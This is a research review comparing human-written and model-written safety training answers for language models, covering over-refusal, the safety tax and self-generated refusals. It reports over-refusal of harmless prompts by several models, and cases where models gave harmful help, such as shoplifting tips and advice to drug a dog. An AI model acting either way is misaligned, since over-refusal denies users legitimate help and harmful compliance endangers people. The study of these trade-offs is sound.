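| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

SFT alone lowered toxicity by 9 per cent without an instruction, 15 per cent with an instruction to be respectful, and 10 per cent with an instruction to be offensive. Reinforcement learning added almost nothing to the reduction when the instruction was to be respectful, and cancelled the reduction when there was no instruction. When the instruction was to be offensive, it made the model much more toxic than GPT-3, presumably because the model had become better at following instructions. On these measures, the SFT-only model looks like the safest of the three.

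Part of the reason may be that the SFT model wrote less. Human raters also judged it the least toxic, but they found its continuations the least plausible and ranked them lowest overall. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it produced very short or degenerate text, which leaves little room for toxic content. The scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fit this explanation. SFT raised the share of true answers by 23 percentage points but the share of true and informative ones by only 2, so nearly all the improvement came from answers that were true but uninformative.

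The strongest result for SFT is the fall in made-up information from 41 to 8 per cent on tasks such as summarising a supplied article. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 17 per cent according to OpenAI's table, or 21 per cent according to the paper. Short answers may have helped SFT here too, since they leave less room for invention.

SFT did not improve the model's scores on two tests of bias. One test, CrowS-Pairs, contains pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as a person's name. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly the model divided its probability between the two sentences, with a score of 1 meaning no preference. GPT-3 scored 0.41 and the SFT model 0.24, so SFT made the preferences stronger. On Winogender, which varies the gender of a pronoun, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.50. Ouyang and colleagues caution that their instructed models seemed more certain of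 their choices whether or not those choices were stereotyped. The scores are therefore not evidence that SFT made the model either more or less prejudiced.

InstructGPT's SFT also reduced the model's abilities more than PALMS had. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a paragraph of text, the largest model's score fell from 27.5 to 15.8. With worked examples in the prompt, the score hardly changed, from 35.3 to 35.9, so the model had probably kept the ability but learned a way of answering that didn't suit the test. That doesn't explain the loss on HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a short passage. Accuracy there fell from 79.1 to 74.1 per cent even with worked examples, whereas PALMS had left it unchanged. The amount of training may explain the difference. PALMS trained the model on 80 answers twice, or 160 readings in all, while InstructGPT's SFT made 16 passes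 over about 13,000 answers, or more than 200,000 readings.

Human-written answers can make a model more dangerous if the people who commission them don't ask for refusals, as an example from the paper shows. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responds with more questions of the same sort, including how to get away with murder, which is useless and therefore fairly harmless. InstructGPT gives several practical tips. This was the model after reinforcement learning, but the contractors had also put helpfulness first when they wrote the demonstrations.

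Ouyang and colleagues compared the SFT model with GPT-3 without fine-tuning. They also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, but compared those models with their own on general quality. The safety figures therefore combine the effect of learning to be an assistant with the effect of any care the contractors took with sensitive prompts.

### LaMDA, Med-PaLM and Llama 2

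For LaMDA, a family of conversational models from Google, people mostly judged the safety of replies rather than writing safe ones. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, had crowdworkers hold 8,000 conversations with the model, some meant to make it misbehave. Other crowdworkers marked whether each reply broke any of a list of safety objectives. The researchers trained LaMDA to predict these marks, then had it generate several candidate replies and discard those it predicted to be unsafe. They also used its predictions to select 800,000 turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, and fine-tuned the model on those. People had presumably written most of that dialogue, but not as examples of safe answers.

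This combination improved safety at every model size, though the model still performed well below the crowdworkers. Increasing the model's size without such training improved safety only a little. The result is good evidence that human judgement is useful in training, but it isn't evidence about human-written safety demonstrations, because the training didn't include any.

Google used hand-written text to improve LaMDA's factual accuracy. Crowdworkers read the model's replies, wrote the search queries they would use to check them, and rewrote the replies to match what they found. Google collected 40,000 turns of dialogue this way. In one conversation after training, the model drafted a claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, whose career was over before her first solo exhibitions. It then ran a search, dropped the claim, and replied that she had practised Japanese flower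 arrangement before turning to sculpture. In tests, known sources supported 73.2 per cent of its replies that made claims about the world.

Correcting the model's own drafts is close to what the theory of imitation recommends. But the rewritten replies are human-edited model drafts, and the trained model also had a search engine that the original lacked. Crowdworkers also made better-supported claims when they had the search tool, so the tool probably explains some of the improvement.

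*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), by Singhal and colleagues at Google, comes closer to testing human-written safety answers. Clinicians wrote a few dozen answers to the kind of medical questions the public asks. The researchers used these answers to create a medical model, Med-PaLM, through prompt tuning, which leaves the original model's weights fixed and adjusts only a short series of vectors placed before each question. Other clinicians judged that about 30 per cent of the original model's answers could lead to harm, compared with about 6 per cent of Med-PaLM's.

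The original model, Flan-PaLM, had already learned to follow instructions, so less of this improvement can come from learning to answer at all. In that respect, the comparison is better than InstructGPT's. Clinicians' own answers to the test questions also had a harm rate of about 6 per cent, but those answers were used only for comparison. They don't show whether human-written training answers are safer than model-written ones, because no version of the model learned from model-written answers.

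By July 2023, hand-written safety answers were one of several parts of safety training. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers for Meta's chat model, with separate examples for helpfulness and safety. Meta stopped collecting examples at 27,540, partly because the model's own answers were by then often competitive with the annotators'. Results improved notably when Meta used these examples instead of millions from other sources. However, examples from different vendors' annotators led to markedly different models, which again suggests that the choice of human authors can matter a good deal.

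Meta then collected over a million preference comparisons and trained a separate reward model for safety, so the finished model's safety can't be credited to the written answers. The comparisons give a rough idea of how much unsafe behavior was left for preference training to remove. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe replies and compared two of the model's replies to each. In the safety data, both replies were safe in 47 per cent of cases, one was unsafe in 18 per cent, and both were unsafe in 35 per cent, so about 44 per cent of all replies were unsafe. This isn't a clean measurement of SFT, because the prompts were unusually hard and the replies came from versions of the model at different stages of training, but it suggests that the model was still easy to provoke after training on the written answers.

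### Nemotron in 2026

The most recent study, Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (December 1, 2026), starts with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open-weight model from NVIDIA that can already answer questions, refuse some of them, and write out its reasoning first. Further safety answers therefore have to improve on the training NVIDIA had already given the model, whereas GPT-3 had received no such training.

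Scale AI also used a different test, its own FORTRESS benchmark, which contains 500 dangerous prompts, such as requests for help with a weapon or an attack, and 500 harmless prompts that resemble them. The harmless prompts reveal over-refusal, which the PALMS test questions could not have detected. Lower scores are better on both sets.

With reasoning switched on, SFT alone cut the model's risk score from 25.8 to 20.8, about a fifth, without adding refusals. Scale AI then trained the model further on tasks and reasoning examples that open-weight models had generated, and with direct preference optimization. This brought the risk score down to 15.3, but the over-refusal score rose from 8.0 to 12.5 per cent over the whole process. SFT thus accounts for nearly half of the total reduction in risk. These results don't show that the first dataset was better than the model-written one, because the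 later stages changed both the data and the training method, and started from a model that had already made the easier gains.

Switching on reasoning lowered the score more than training did. With reasoning off, the untrained model scored 56.4, and the full training lowered this to 38.1. Switching reasoning on without any training lowered it to 25.8. The models in PALMS and InstructGPT had no reasoning mode, so those results may overstate how much a current model would gain from more demonstrations.

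To stop a larger Nemotron model from profiling people by traits such as religion or national origin, Scale AI used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. The model went from declining 8 per cent of such requests on the first try to declining 59 per cent, and it still completed 99.8 per cent of the lawful versions of the same tasks. Scale AI sells training data, which gives it a commercial reason to favour demonstrations, so its choice of another method suggests that they are not always the obvious tool. That commercial interest is also a reason for caution about the SFT result, since Scale AI made both the training data and the benchmark.

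Scale AI says that its Red Team, the staff who look for ways to make models misbehave, created the prompts in the SFT dataset. It doesn't say whether the answers were written by people, edited by people or generated entirely by a model. The drop from 25.8 to 20.8 is real in any case, but if a model wrote the answers, it is evidence for synthetic data.

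## Experiments that vary the number and wording of demonstrations

PALMS changed GPT-3's answers on sensitive topics with only 80 demonstrations. If so few are enough, the model may already be able to give safe answers, and training may mainly change when it gives them. Researchers have since tested this by training on small or controlled numbers of answers. Others have kept the number fixed and changed the wording to see which part of an answer has the effect.

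### LIMA

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training. People wrote nearly all the answers, though mostly for other purposes. The researchers took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a creative writing forum on Reddit. They wrote 200 themselves in a uniform tone and lightly edited 50 examples from a collection of language tasks.

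Only 13 of the 1,000 prompts were toxic or malicious. For these, the researchers wrote answers that refused all or part of the request and explained why. They gave the trained model 30 potentially sensitive prompts and judged 80 per cent of its replies safe. It did worse on the ten with malicious intent, answering six safely. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to slip something into a barking dog's food, it recommended Benadryl and claimed to have used it on dogs before.

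Zhou and colleagues report no result for a copy trained without the 13 answers, so those answers may have contributed nothing to the 80 per cent. A later test suggests that 13 were too few. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) used AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, to test smaller Llama 2 models tuned on the LIMA data. After tuning, the rate of harmful answers rose from 66 to 84 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 80 to 82 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter model. The other 987 examples had probably taught the models to do as they were asked.

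LIMA did better on general quality. Crowdworkers judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43 per cent of 300 prompts. They also preferred its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 model-written demonstrations. Human authorship may not explain that preference, because the researchers also selected LIMA's examples much more carefully. In a separate test on a smaller model, they compared filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, all written by people. Filtering raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale, whereas increasing the number of filtered answers up to 16-fold made no difference.

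Zhou and colleagues propose that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style or format to use with people. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If they are right, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning. As support, they note that adding 30 conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in live conversation from 45 to 76 per cent.

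### Tests of the style hypothesis

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared chat models with their base models token by token. They had Llama-2-chat write an answer, then checked what the base model would have predicted at each position, given the same preceding text. The base model's first choice matched 77.7 per cent of the time. The largest differences were in stylistic words such as "However" and refusal words such as "sorry", and they were concentrated near the start of the answer. The 77.7 per cent figure understates the change, because one token can turn an answer into a refusal and because the base model was continuing text that the chat model had begun.

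Their experiment with prompts is more persuasive. They left the base model's weights unchanged and put a short instruction to be helpful and responsible, along with a few sample answers, before the user's question. ChatGPT rated the safety of replies to 200 harmful prompts from 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 without the instruction and samples, 4.29 with three samples and 4.97 with eight, close to Llama-2-chat's 5.00. Llama 2 70B went from 1.50 to 4.88 with a single sample answer about renewable energy. The 70B model can't have learned to refuse from that sample, so it must already have been able to, and the instruction was enough to make it refuse.

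To find where in the model fine-tuning has its effect, Chen and colleagues trained only the last layer of Llama 2, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, to imitate Llama-2-chat. The 7-billion-parameter model then gave no harmful answers on AdvBench, the same as the full chat model. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 14 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the chat model and 4 per cent for the base model. Refusing openly harmful requests therefore seems to need a shallower change to the model than solving mathematics problems does.

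*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports similar evidence from an experiment that switched off the attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of a text) most important for reasoning. The model reasoned much worse but still refused harmful prompts. This suggests that training on refusals may not teach moral reasoning, though harder cases might still need those heads.

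A shallow change can also be fragile. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. One reason it gives is that people writing demonstrations don't naturally write answers that start to comply and then refuse. Models trained on these demonstrations therefore lack practice in recovering from mistakes, as the theory of imitation predicts.

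The evidence supports the hypothesis less well for reasoning. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 examples of a task. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling, and accuracy grew roughly as a power of the number of examples. They also trained Llama 3 8B on either the LIMA data or 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The model trained on LIMA solved 14.7 per cent of test problems and the model trained on mathematics solved 46.5 per cent, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answers 84 per cent of the time. Preference judgements were also the main evidence for LIMA's quality, so that evidence may partly reflect style. Raghavendra and colleagues worked at Scale AI, which benefits from a finding that more data helps, but the accuracy scores don't depend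 on anyone's opinion. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also concludes that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier work on chat models suggested.

Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the length of computer programs. Let $C(T_\delta)$ be the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of $\delta$ on task $T$, and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ the length if the program can also use a model's weights $\theta$. The information the model contains about the task is then

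$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

On this definition, the hypothesis is that a very short program is enough for many difficult tasks once it can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so the researchers built programs out of prompts, training data or small changes to the weights, and measured their size. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance could take megabytes or gigabytes with a model that had only been pretrained, but far less after post-training. A pretrained model can therefore have an ability that still takes a lot of data to bring out. The researchers tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the amount needed for safe behavior is still an open question.

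### Adding safety answers in measured doses

The best-known experiment that varies the number of demonstrations is in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safe answers, though people sometimes cite the paper as evidence for the value of human demonstrations. The researchers gave the model 2,000 questions from a set that Anthropic's hired workers had used to provoke bad behavior, and reviewed its answers by hand. Most of the answers were refusals, typically starting with "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model". A model also wrote the 20,000 ordinary demonstrations, which came from Alpaca.

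"Safety-Tuned LLaMAs" compared a copy of LLaMA 7B trained on ordinary demonstrations alone with copies that had 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety answers added. This is a better test than InstructGPT because every copy had the same practice at answering questions. The copy trained without safety answers gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall with the first 100 safety answers, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large reduction. The paper's headline figure of 3 per cent corresponds to about 600 safety answers. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed similar patterns.

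General ability hardly changed with any number of safety answers tested, as scores on three question-answering tests stayed within 0.6 points of those for the model trained without safety answers. None of these tests requires a long chain of reasoning, so they would probably not detect most of a safety tax, the loss of reasoning ability that can follow safety training.

The wording of the prompts also mattered. Bianchi and colleagues rewrote questions such as "How do I break into a house?" as instructions to write a guide to doing it. Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions at test time more often than models trained on the rewritten versions. This suggests that a few hundred examples did not teach the models why burglary is wrong, since the change in wording should then have made little difference.

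One safety score came from a classifier trained on some of the same questions as the models, and another came from OpenAI's moderation service, which may favour answers in the style of an OpenAI model. The researchers also did not test jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training. The result is still good evidence that a modest number of safety answers reduces compliance with direct harmful requests, and that people do not have to write those answers.

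### Over-refusal and how to measure it

Models trained on too many safety answers refused harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested them on 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of safe questions that contain alarming words. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I shoot a photo?") and others have a harmless target, such as killing weeds. The model trained on 2,000 safety answers responded to more than half of the prompts with exaggerated caution. They suspect that the training set had too few harmless questions of this sort, which would make the mixture the cause rather than the number of safety answers.

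Researchers now use larger sets and have another model label the replies. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 214 prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. A classifier labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of replies with either refusal label. Counting only direct refusals would miss replies in which the model avoids a question without saying that it won't answer.

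Older over-refusal sets have become too easy for many current models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran 7,664 prompts on six commercial models and found these sets close to saturated. Jordan also separates the model's own refusals from blocks by the provider's separate classifier. A study of demonstrations needs to make the same distinction, because training the model on different answers would not change the classifier.

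Over-refusal persists in some fields, though ordinary medical questions seldom cause it. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-5.4 outright refused 0.06 per cent of 3,600 questions. But *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of 60 attempts (92 per cent) at harmless biology research prompts, while Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6 per cent across the whole set, including the borderline prompts. The 60 attempts used only 12 different prompts, so 92 per cent is not a reliable estimate for biology in general, but a gap this wide suggests that developers have made very different choices.

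### Separating the refusal from the reason

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, investigated which part of a safety answer causes over-refusal. They took 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' answers and had Llama 3.3 70B divide each into a refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale, the explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained base models on different arrangements of these parts, together with 1,024 ordinary demonstrations. Safety answers thus made up a fifth of the training set, far more than 3 per cent, which may be why over-refusal was so common. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares of requests that the model answered were:

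| Form of the safety answers | Harmful requests (AdvBench) | Harmful requests (MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless lookalikes (XSTest) | Harmless lookalikes (OKTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Reason, then refusal | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reason | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
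| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Removing the refusal statement let the model answer many more harmless questions, and naming the requested act helped further. A reason such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" gives the model a way to distinguish between requests, whereas "this kind of behavior is illegal" would fit almost any refusal.

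The polite opener "Thank you for asking!" has nothing to do with safety, but it caused nearly as much over-refusal as the standard apology, so words of refusal are not the only problem. In this training set, any fixed opening appears only on answers to harmful requests, so a model may learn to produce it whenever a request contains an alarming word, and then continue with a warning. Varying the refusal statement reduced the effect. Kim and Kim wrote the 15 variants by hand, and these are almost the only human writing in the experiment.

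Another experiment added the refusal statement only to answers about one keyword, such as "shoot" or "money". When the keyword was "shoot", the share of harmless questions containing that word that the model answered fell from 88 to 72 per cent. It stayed at 88 to 90 per cent when the keyword was a different one. The result for "money" is less clear, because the share of harmless "money" questions answered fell from 60 to 36 per cent with that keyword but also fell to 42 per cent with any of the others.

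Training on reasons alone, without the refusal statement, made the models slightly less safe on direct requests. Compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 2 to 6 per cent in Llama and from 0 to 6 per cent in Mistral 7B. On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, however, average compliance was slightly lower than with the refusal statement. For most uses, answering 20 to 30 more of every 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would be worth a few more failures on direct requests, though not if the failures involved weapons.

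### Adding an opening phrase

Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026), in *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, question the usual practice of removing stock openings from training data. They fine-tuned three small reasoning models on answers rewritten by GPT-4.1, with an opening added to 0, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the examples. A typical opening was "Certainly! Here's a clear and logically structured explanation with deep reasoning." The table gives scores for the 0 and 100 per cent conditions, and higher is better on every measure.

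| Model | Openings | WildJailbreak (safety) | StrongReject (safety) | JailbreakBench (safety) | GSM8K (mathematics) | TruthfulQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 8B | 0% | 60.0 | 36.0 | 53.3 | 65.7 | 56.5 |
| R1 8B | 100% | 64.4 | 41.0 | 61.0 | 72.3 | 47.5 |
| R1 7B | 0% | 60.4 | 23.0 | 50.3 | 87.7 | 43.5 |
| R1 7B | 100% | 62.4 | 26.0 | 55.3 | 88.0 | 39.0 |
| R1 1.5B | 0% | 40.0 | 6.0 | 44.7 | 55.0 | 31.5 |
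| R1 1.5B | 100% | 40.0 | 5.0 | 48.7 | 51.7 | 23.5 |

The 8-billion-parameter model improved on all three safety tests and in mathematics, but the 7-billion-parameter model improved less and the smallest hardly improved. Multiple-choice factual accuracy fell in every model. With about 200 questions, a score near 60 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could explain many of the differences. Tomar and colleagues report no test on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Since Kim and Kim found that a fixed opening increases over-refusal, some of the gain in safety may come from the models refusing more requests of all kinds.

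Tomar and colleagues' explanation is that openings are hard to predict and so produce large updates to the weights. In the mathematics data, the average loss on "Certainly" was 12.6, or a probability of about 1 in 300,000, compared with an average loss of 2.1 for all tokens. But four of the five openings began with that word, so a model that had learned to use them would give it a probability of about 80 per cent, for a loss of 0.22. The high average suggests that the models barely learned the openings. It's also unclear where the openings were placed, because the paper's formula attaches them to the user's prompt while its discussion describes them as the start of the answer.

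### What small doses imply about human authors

For direct requests, a few hundred safety answers probably mostly activate something the model already has, since a prompt can produce much the same behavior without training. If so, an author has little to teach the model about harm, and GPT-3.5-turbo's answers can work because they only need to show which kind of response to give. This reasoning doesn't extend to moral problems that pretraining covered badly, where there may be nothing suitable to activate, or to long reasoning, which kept improving with more examples.

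Small doses also make it more practical for people to write the demonstrations. At half an hour each, one person could write 500 answers in about six weeks. At around 50 words each, the answers would total 25,000 words. The two gigabytes that testingthewaters proposes would be more than ten thousand times as long. The dose experiments are therefore a better argument against collecting human refusals on that scale than against having people write them.

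Wording clearly matters, whoever the author is. Kim and Kim raised the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama answered from 39 to 80 per cent by rearranging and editing model-written text. None of these experiments varied the author while keeping the style of wording fixed, so they can't show whether wording matters more than authorship. A thoughtful writer might give specific reasons without being told to, but a developer can also ask a model for them. If a style guide required every human writer to begin with the same apology, their answers would probably cause the same over-refusal as GPT-3.5-turbo's.

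## Experiments that change who wrote the safe answers

A researcher could test whether people write better safe answers than models do by collecting answers to the same harmful prompts from people, from another model and from the model to be trained, then training a separate copy of that model on each set. Seven studies from 2025 and 2026 make roughly this comparison, but none includes a set known to have been written by people. They can show whether changing the author matters, and sometimes why, but not how human-written answers would compare.

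One of the seven, *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used no human-written answers, although it concludes that models learn safety best from their own outputs rather than from those of "stronger models or humans". Its "human-chosen" answers came from a public dataset, SafeRLHF, for which people had picked answers written by versions of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The experiment also used preference training rather than SFT. It trained six models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to the same 10,000 prompts. Models complied with harmful requests least often when both answers in each pair were their own and a reward model had ranked them. They did worst when the preferred answer came directly from elsewhere, for example from GPT-4o, and the rejected one was their own.

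The likely reason is that the model could identify the preferred answers by GPT-4o's style. A simple classifier could easily tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, so the model could lower its loss by imitating GPT-4o's style without becoming safer. Human writing would probably be just as easy to recognise, so developers who pair human-written answers with a model's rejected ones may have the same problem. SFT has no rejected answers, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

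### The safety tax

Safety training can reduce a reasoning model's ability to reason. Huang and colleagues (2025) named this loss the safety tax. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspect that it comes from a distribution gap, meaning that the training answers differ from those the model would produce itself.

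Xie and colleagues tested whether it matters who wrote the safety examples used to train s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model. They used three sets of about 1,000 examples each. In DirectRefusal, every reasoning trace is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long traces and the answers in STAR-1. GPT-4o and a smaller version of R1 supplied the reasoning in R1-ACT. Xie and colleagues trained one copy of s1.1-7B on each original set. They then had s1.1-7B rewrite the traces and answers in its own words, and trained another copy on each rewritten set.

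| Training set | Reasoning accuracy, original wording | Safe replies, original wording | Reasoning accuracy, reworded | Safe replies, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 99.5% | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 98.4% | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 98.4% | 42.3% | 98.4% |

Before this training, the model's reasoning accuracy was 57.8 per cent, and 38.3 per cent of its replies were safe. Training on DirectRefusal made almost all its replies safe but cut its reasoning accuracy by two thirds. Rewording the refusals prevented most of that loss. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 81.4 to 10.2 per cent with the original refusals but only to 65.6 per cent with the reworded ones. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model showed the same pattern with smaller losses.

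Xie and colleagues blame text that the model didn't write itself, whether it comes from another model or "a human labeler", but they had no human-written dataset to test this on. They don't say who wrote the refusals in DirectRefusal.

Rewording can change how varied the training text is as well as who wrote it. The original DirectRefusal trains the model a thousand times to think one fixed sentence and stop, while the reworded version uses varied sentences. Kim and Kim had reduced over-refusal by varying the refusal statement, which suggests that variety can help whoever the author is. Having a different model do the rewording could have separated the effect of variety from that of authorship, but Xie and colleagues report no such test. Rewording helped least with STAR-1, whose traces were already varied.

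The strength of the training matters too. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced that dataset, reports that five models trained on it lost an average of only 1.1 points of reasoning accuracy, compared with 17.1 points in Xie and colleagues' experiment. All five models had already trained on R1's output, so R1's safe answers were probably close to what they would have written themselves, which supports the distribution gap as an explanation. But Xie and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high, so each training step moved the weights further. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, tried four learning rates on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that high ones damaged its reasoning. They recommend a tenth of the rate Xie and colleagues used. Part of the safety tax may therefore come from heavy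 training rather than from outside text.

Xie and colleagues' test of lighter training is hard to interpret. They used a form of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. Training on the original refusals left average safety unchanged at 38.3 per cent, while training on the reworded refusals raised it to 98.7 per cent. Neither reduced reasoning performance. The complete lack of change with the original refusals suggests that training on them may not have worked, so the comparison is not strong evidence for rewording.

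Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on only ten examples from each set. Average safety rose to 89.3 per cent with DirectRefusal, 98.2 per cent with STAR-1 and 88.4 per cent with R1-ACT. PALMS had needed 80 answers, so this strengthens the case that a model can already refuse direct requests and only has to learn when. But the ten-example models answered only 30 to 52 per cent of the harmless questions in XSTest, all of which the original model had answered. This is partly because the ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests. The full R1-ACT set includes 100 harmless ones, and the model trained on it answered 81 per cent. The paper gives no reasoning scores for the ten-example models. A human-written version of this test would need only ten careful answers, which one person could write in a day.

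### The smallest change that makes a model safe

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for training a model on its own safe answers. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats, to express how far training has to move a model. To compute the divergence, one draws answers from the training target, divides each answer's probability under the target by its probability under the original model, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios.

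Let $p$ be the model's original distribution of answers to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of them that pass a safety filter, and $p^{+}$ the distribution of the answers that pass. For any target $r$ that contains only safe answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\ln \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

Every safe answer is $1/\alpha$ times as probable under $p^{+}$ as under $p$, so each logarithm is the sum of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and a term that compares $r$ with $p^{+}$. The average of that term is never negative, and it is zero only if $r$ and $p^{+}$ are the same. The closest safe target is therefore the model's own answers with the unsafe ones removed.

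Suppose a model asked for the former girlfriend's address helps the man 80 per cent of the time, refuses carefully 15 per cent of the time and refuses curtly 5 per cent of the time. Only 20 per cent of its answers pass the filter, so any safe target has a KL divergence from the original model of at least $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61 nats. The model's own safe answers, with three careful refusals to every curt one, have exactly this minimum divergence. The divergence is 1.90 nats if an outside author always gives the careful refusal, and 3.00 nats if the author always gives the curt one. If an author always gives an answer that had one chance in a million under the original model, it is 13.8 nats.

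Staying close makes sense if the model already has good answers and needs to give them more often, but less so if the answers are supposed to teach it something new. The scholars in testingthewaters's proposal would write answers that the model seldom or never gives, and the extra nats would partly reflect what the scholars added. Lee and colleagues caution that the divergence alone doesn't determine how well the trained model performs.

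Their method, ThinkSafe, departs somewhat from the closest target because a model that nearly always complies produces few safe answers to keep. Lee and colleagues therefore put an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. A classifier discards the unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest without the instruction. The instruction can change how common each kind of refusal is. If it made three in four safe answers curt in the example above, the target would be 2.16 nats from the original model, farther than the target set by the outside author who always refuses carefully. Lee and colleagues prove a condition under which ThinkSafe stays closer to the original model than another model's text would, but the condition doesn't always hold.

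### Tests of self-generated answers

Lee and colleagues tested ThinkSafe on seven reasoning models. The failure score in the table is the average of three harmful-reply rates and one over-refusal rate, so lower is better.

| Model | Failures before | Failures, STAR-1 | Failures, ThinkSafe | Reasoning before | Reasoning, STAR-1 | Reasoning, ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.2% | 41.9% | 29.7% | 45.0% | 41.7% | 44.0% |
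| Qwen3 4B | 22.6% | 20.4% | 5.1% | 74.5% | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.6% | 15.4% | 4.5% | 76.1% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 39.1% | 13.6% | 19.1% | 67.7% | 64.5% | 67.6% |

ThinkSafe had the lowest failure score on all seven models except R1-Distill 8B. The self-generated answers were also much more familiar to the models. For Qwen3 1.7B, they had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1. The safety tax was small whoever wrote the answers, possibly because Lee and colleagues used LoRA throughout. Even DirectRefusal, which had badly damaged s1.1-7B's reasoning, lowered Qwen3 0.6B's reasoning accuracy by only 4.3 points and raised Qwen3 8B's by 1.9.

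STAR-1 and ThinkSafe use different prompts, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. A smaller experiment comes closer by having Qwen3 1.7B and R1-Distill 1.5B answer the same prompts with the same instruction to refuse, then training each on the other's answers. R1-Distill's failure score improved by 14.3 points with Qwen's answers and 8.0 points with its own, so Qwen's answers made it safer than its own did. But the exchange damaged reasoning in both models. Qwen's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, compared with half a point when it trained on its own answers. On this evidence, self-generated text is better for preserving reasoning but doesn't always make a model safest.

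Lee and colleagues also tried filtering without the instruction to refuse, which should come closer to the theoretical optimum, but Qwen3 8B's failure score rose from 19.6 to 21.3 per cent. However, they kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers to it were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely 20 per cent of the time would pass about once in 3,000 attempts, so the training set consisted mostly of prompts that the model already handled well.

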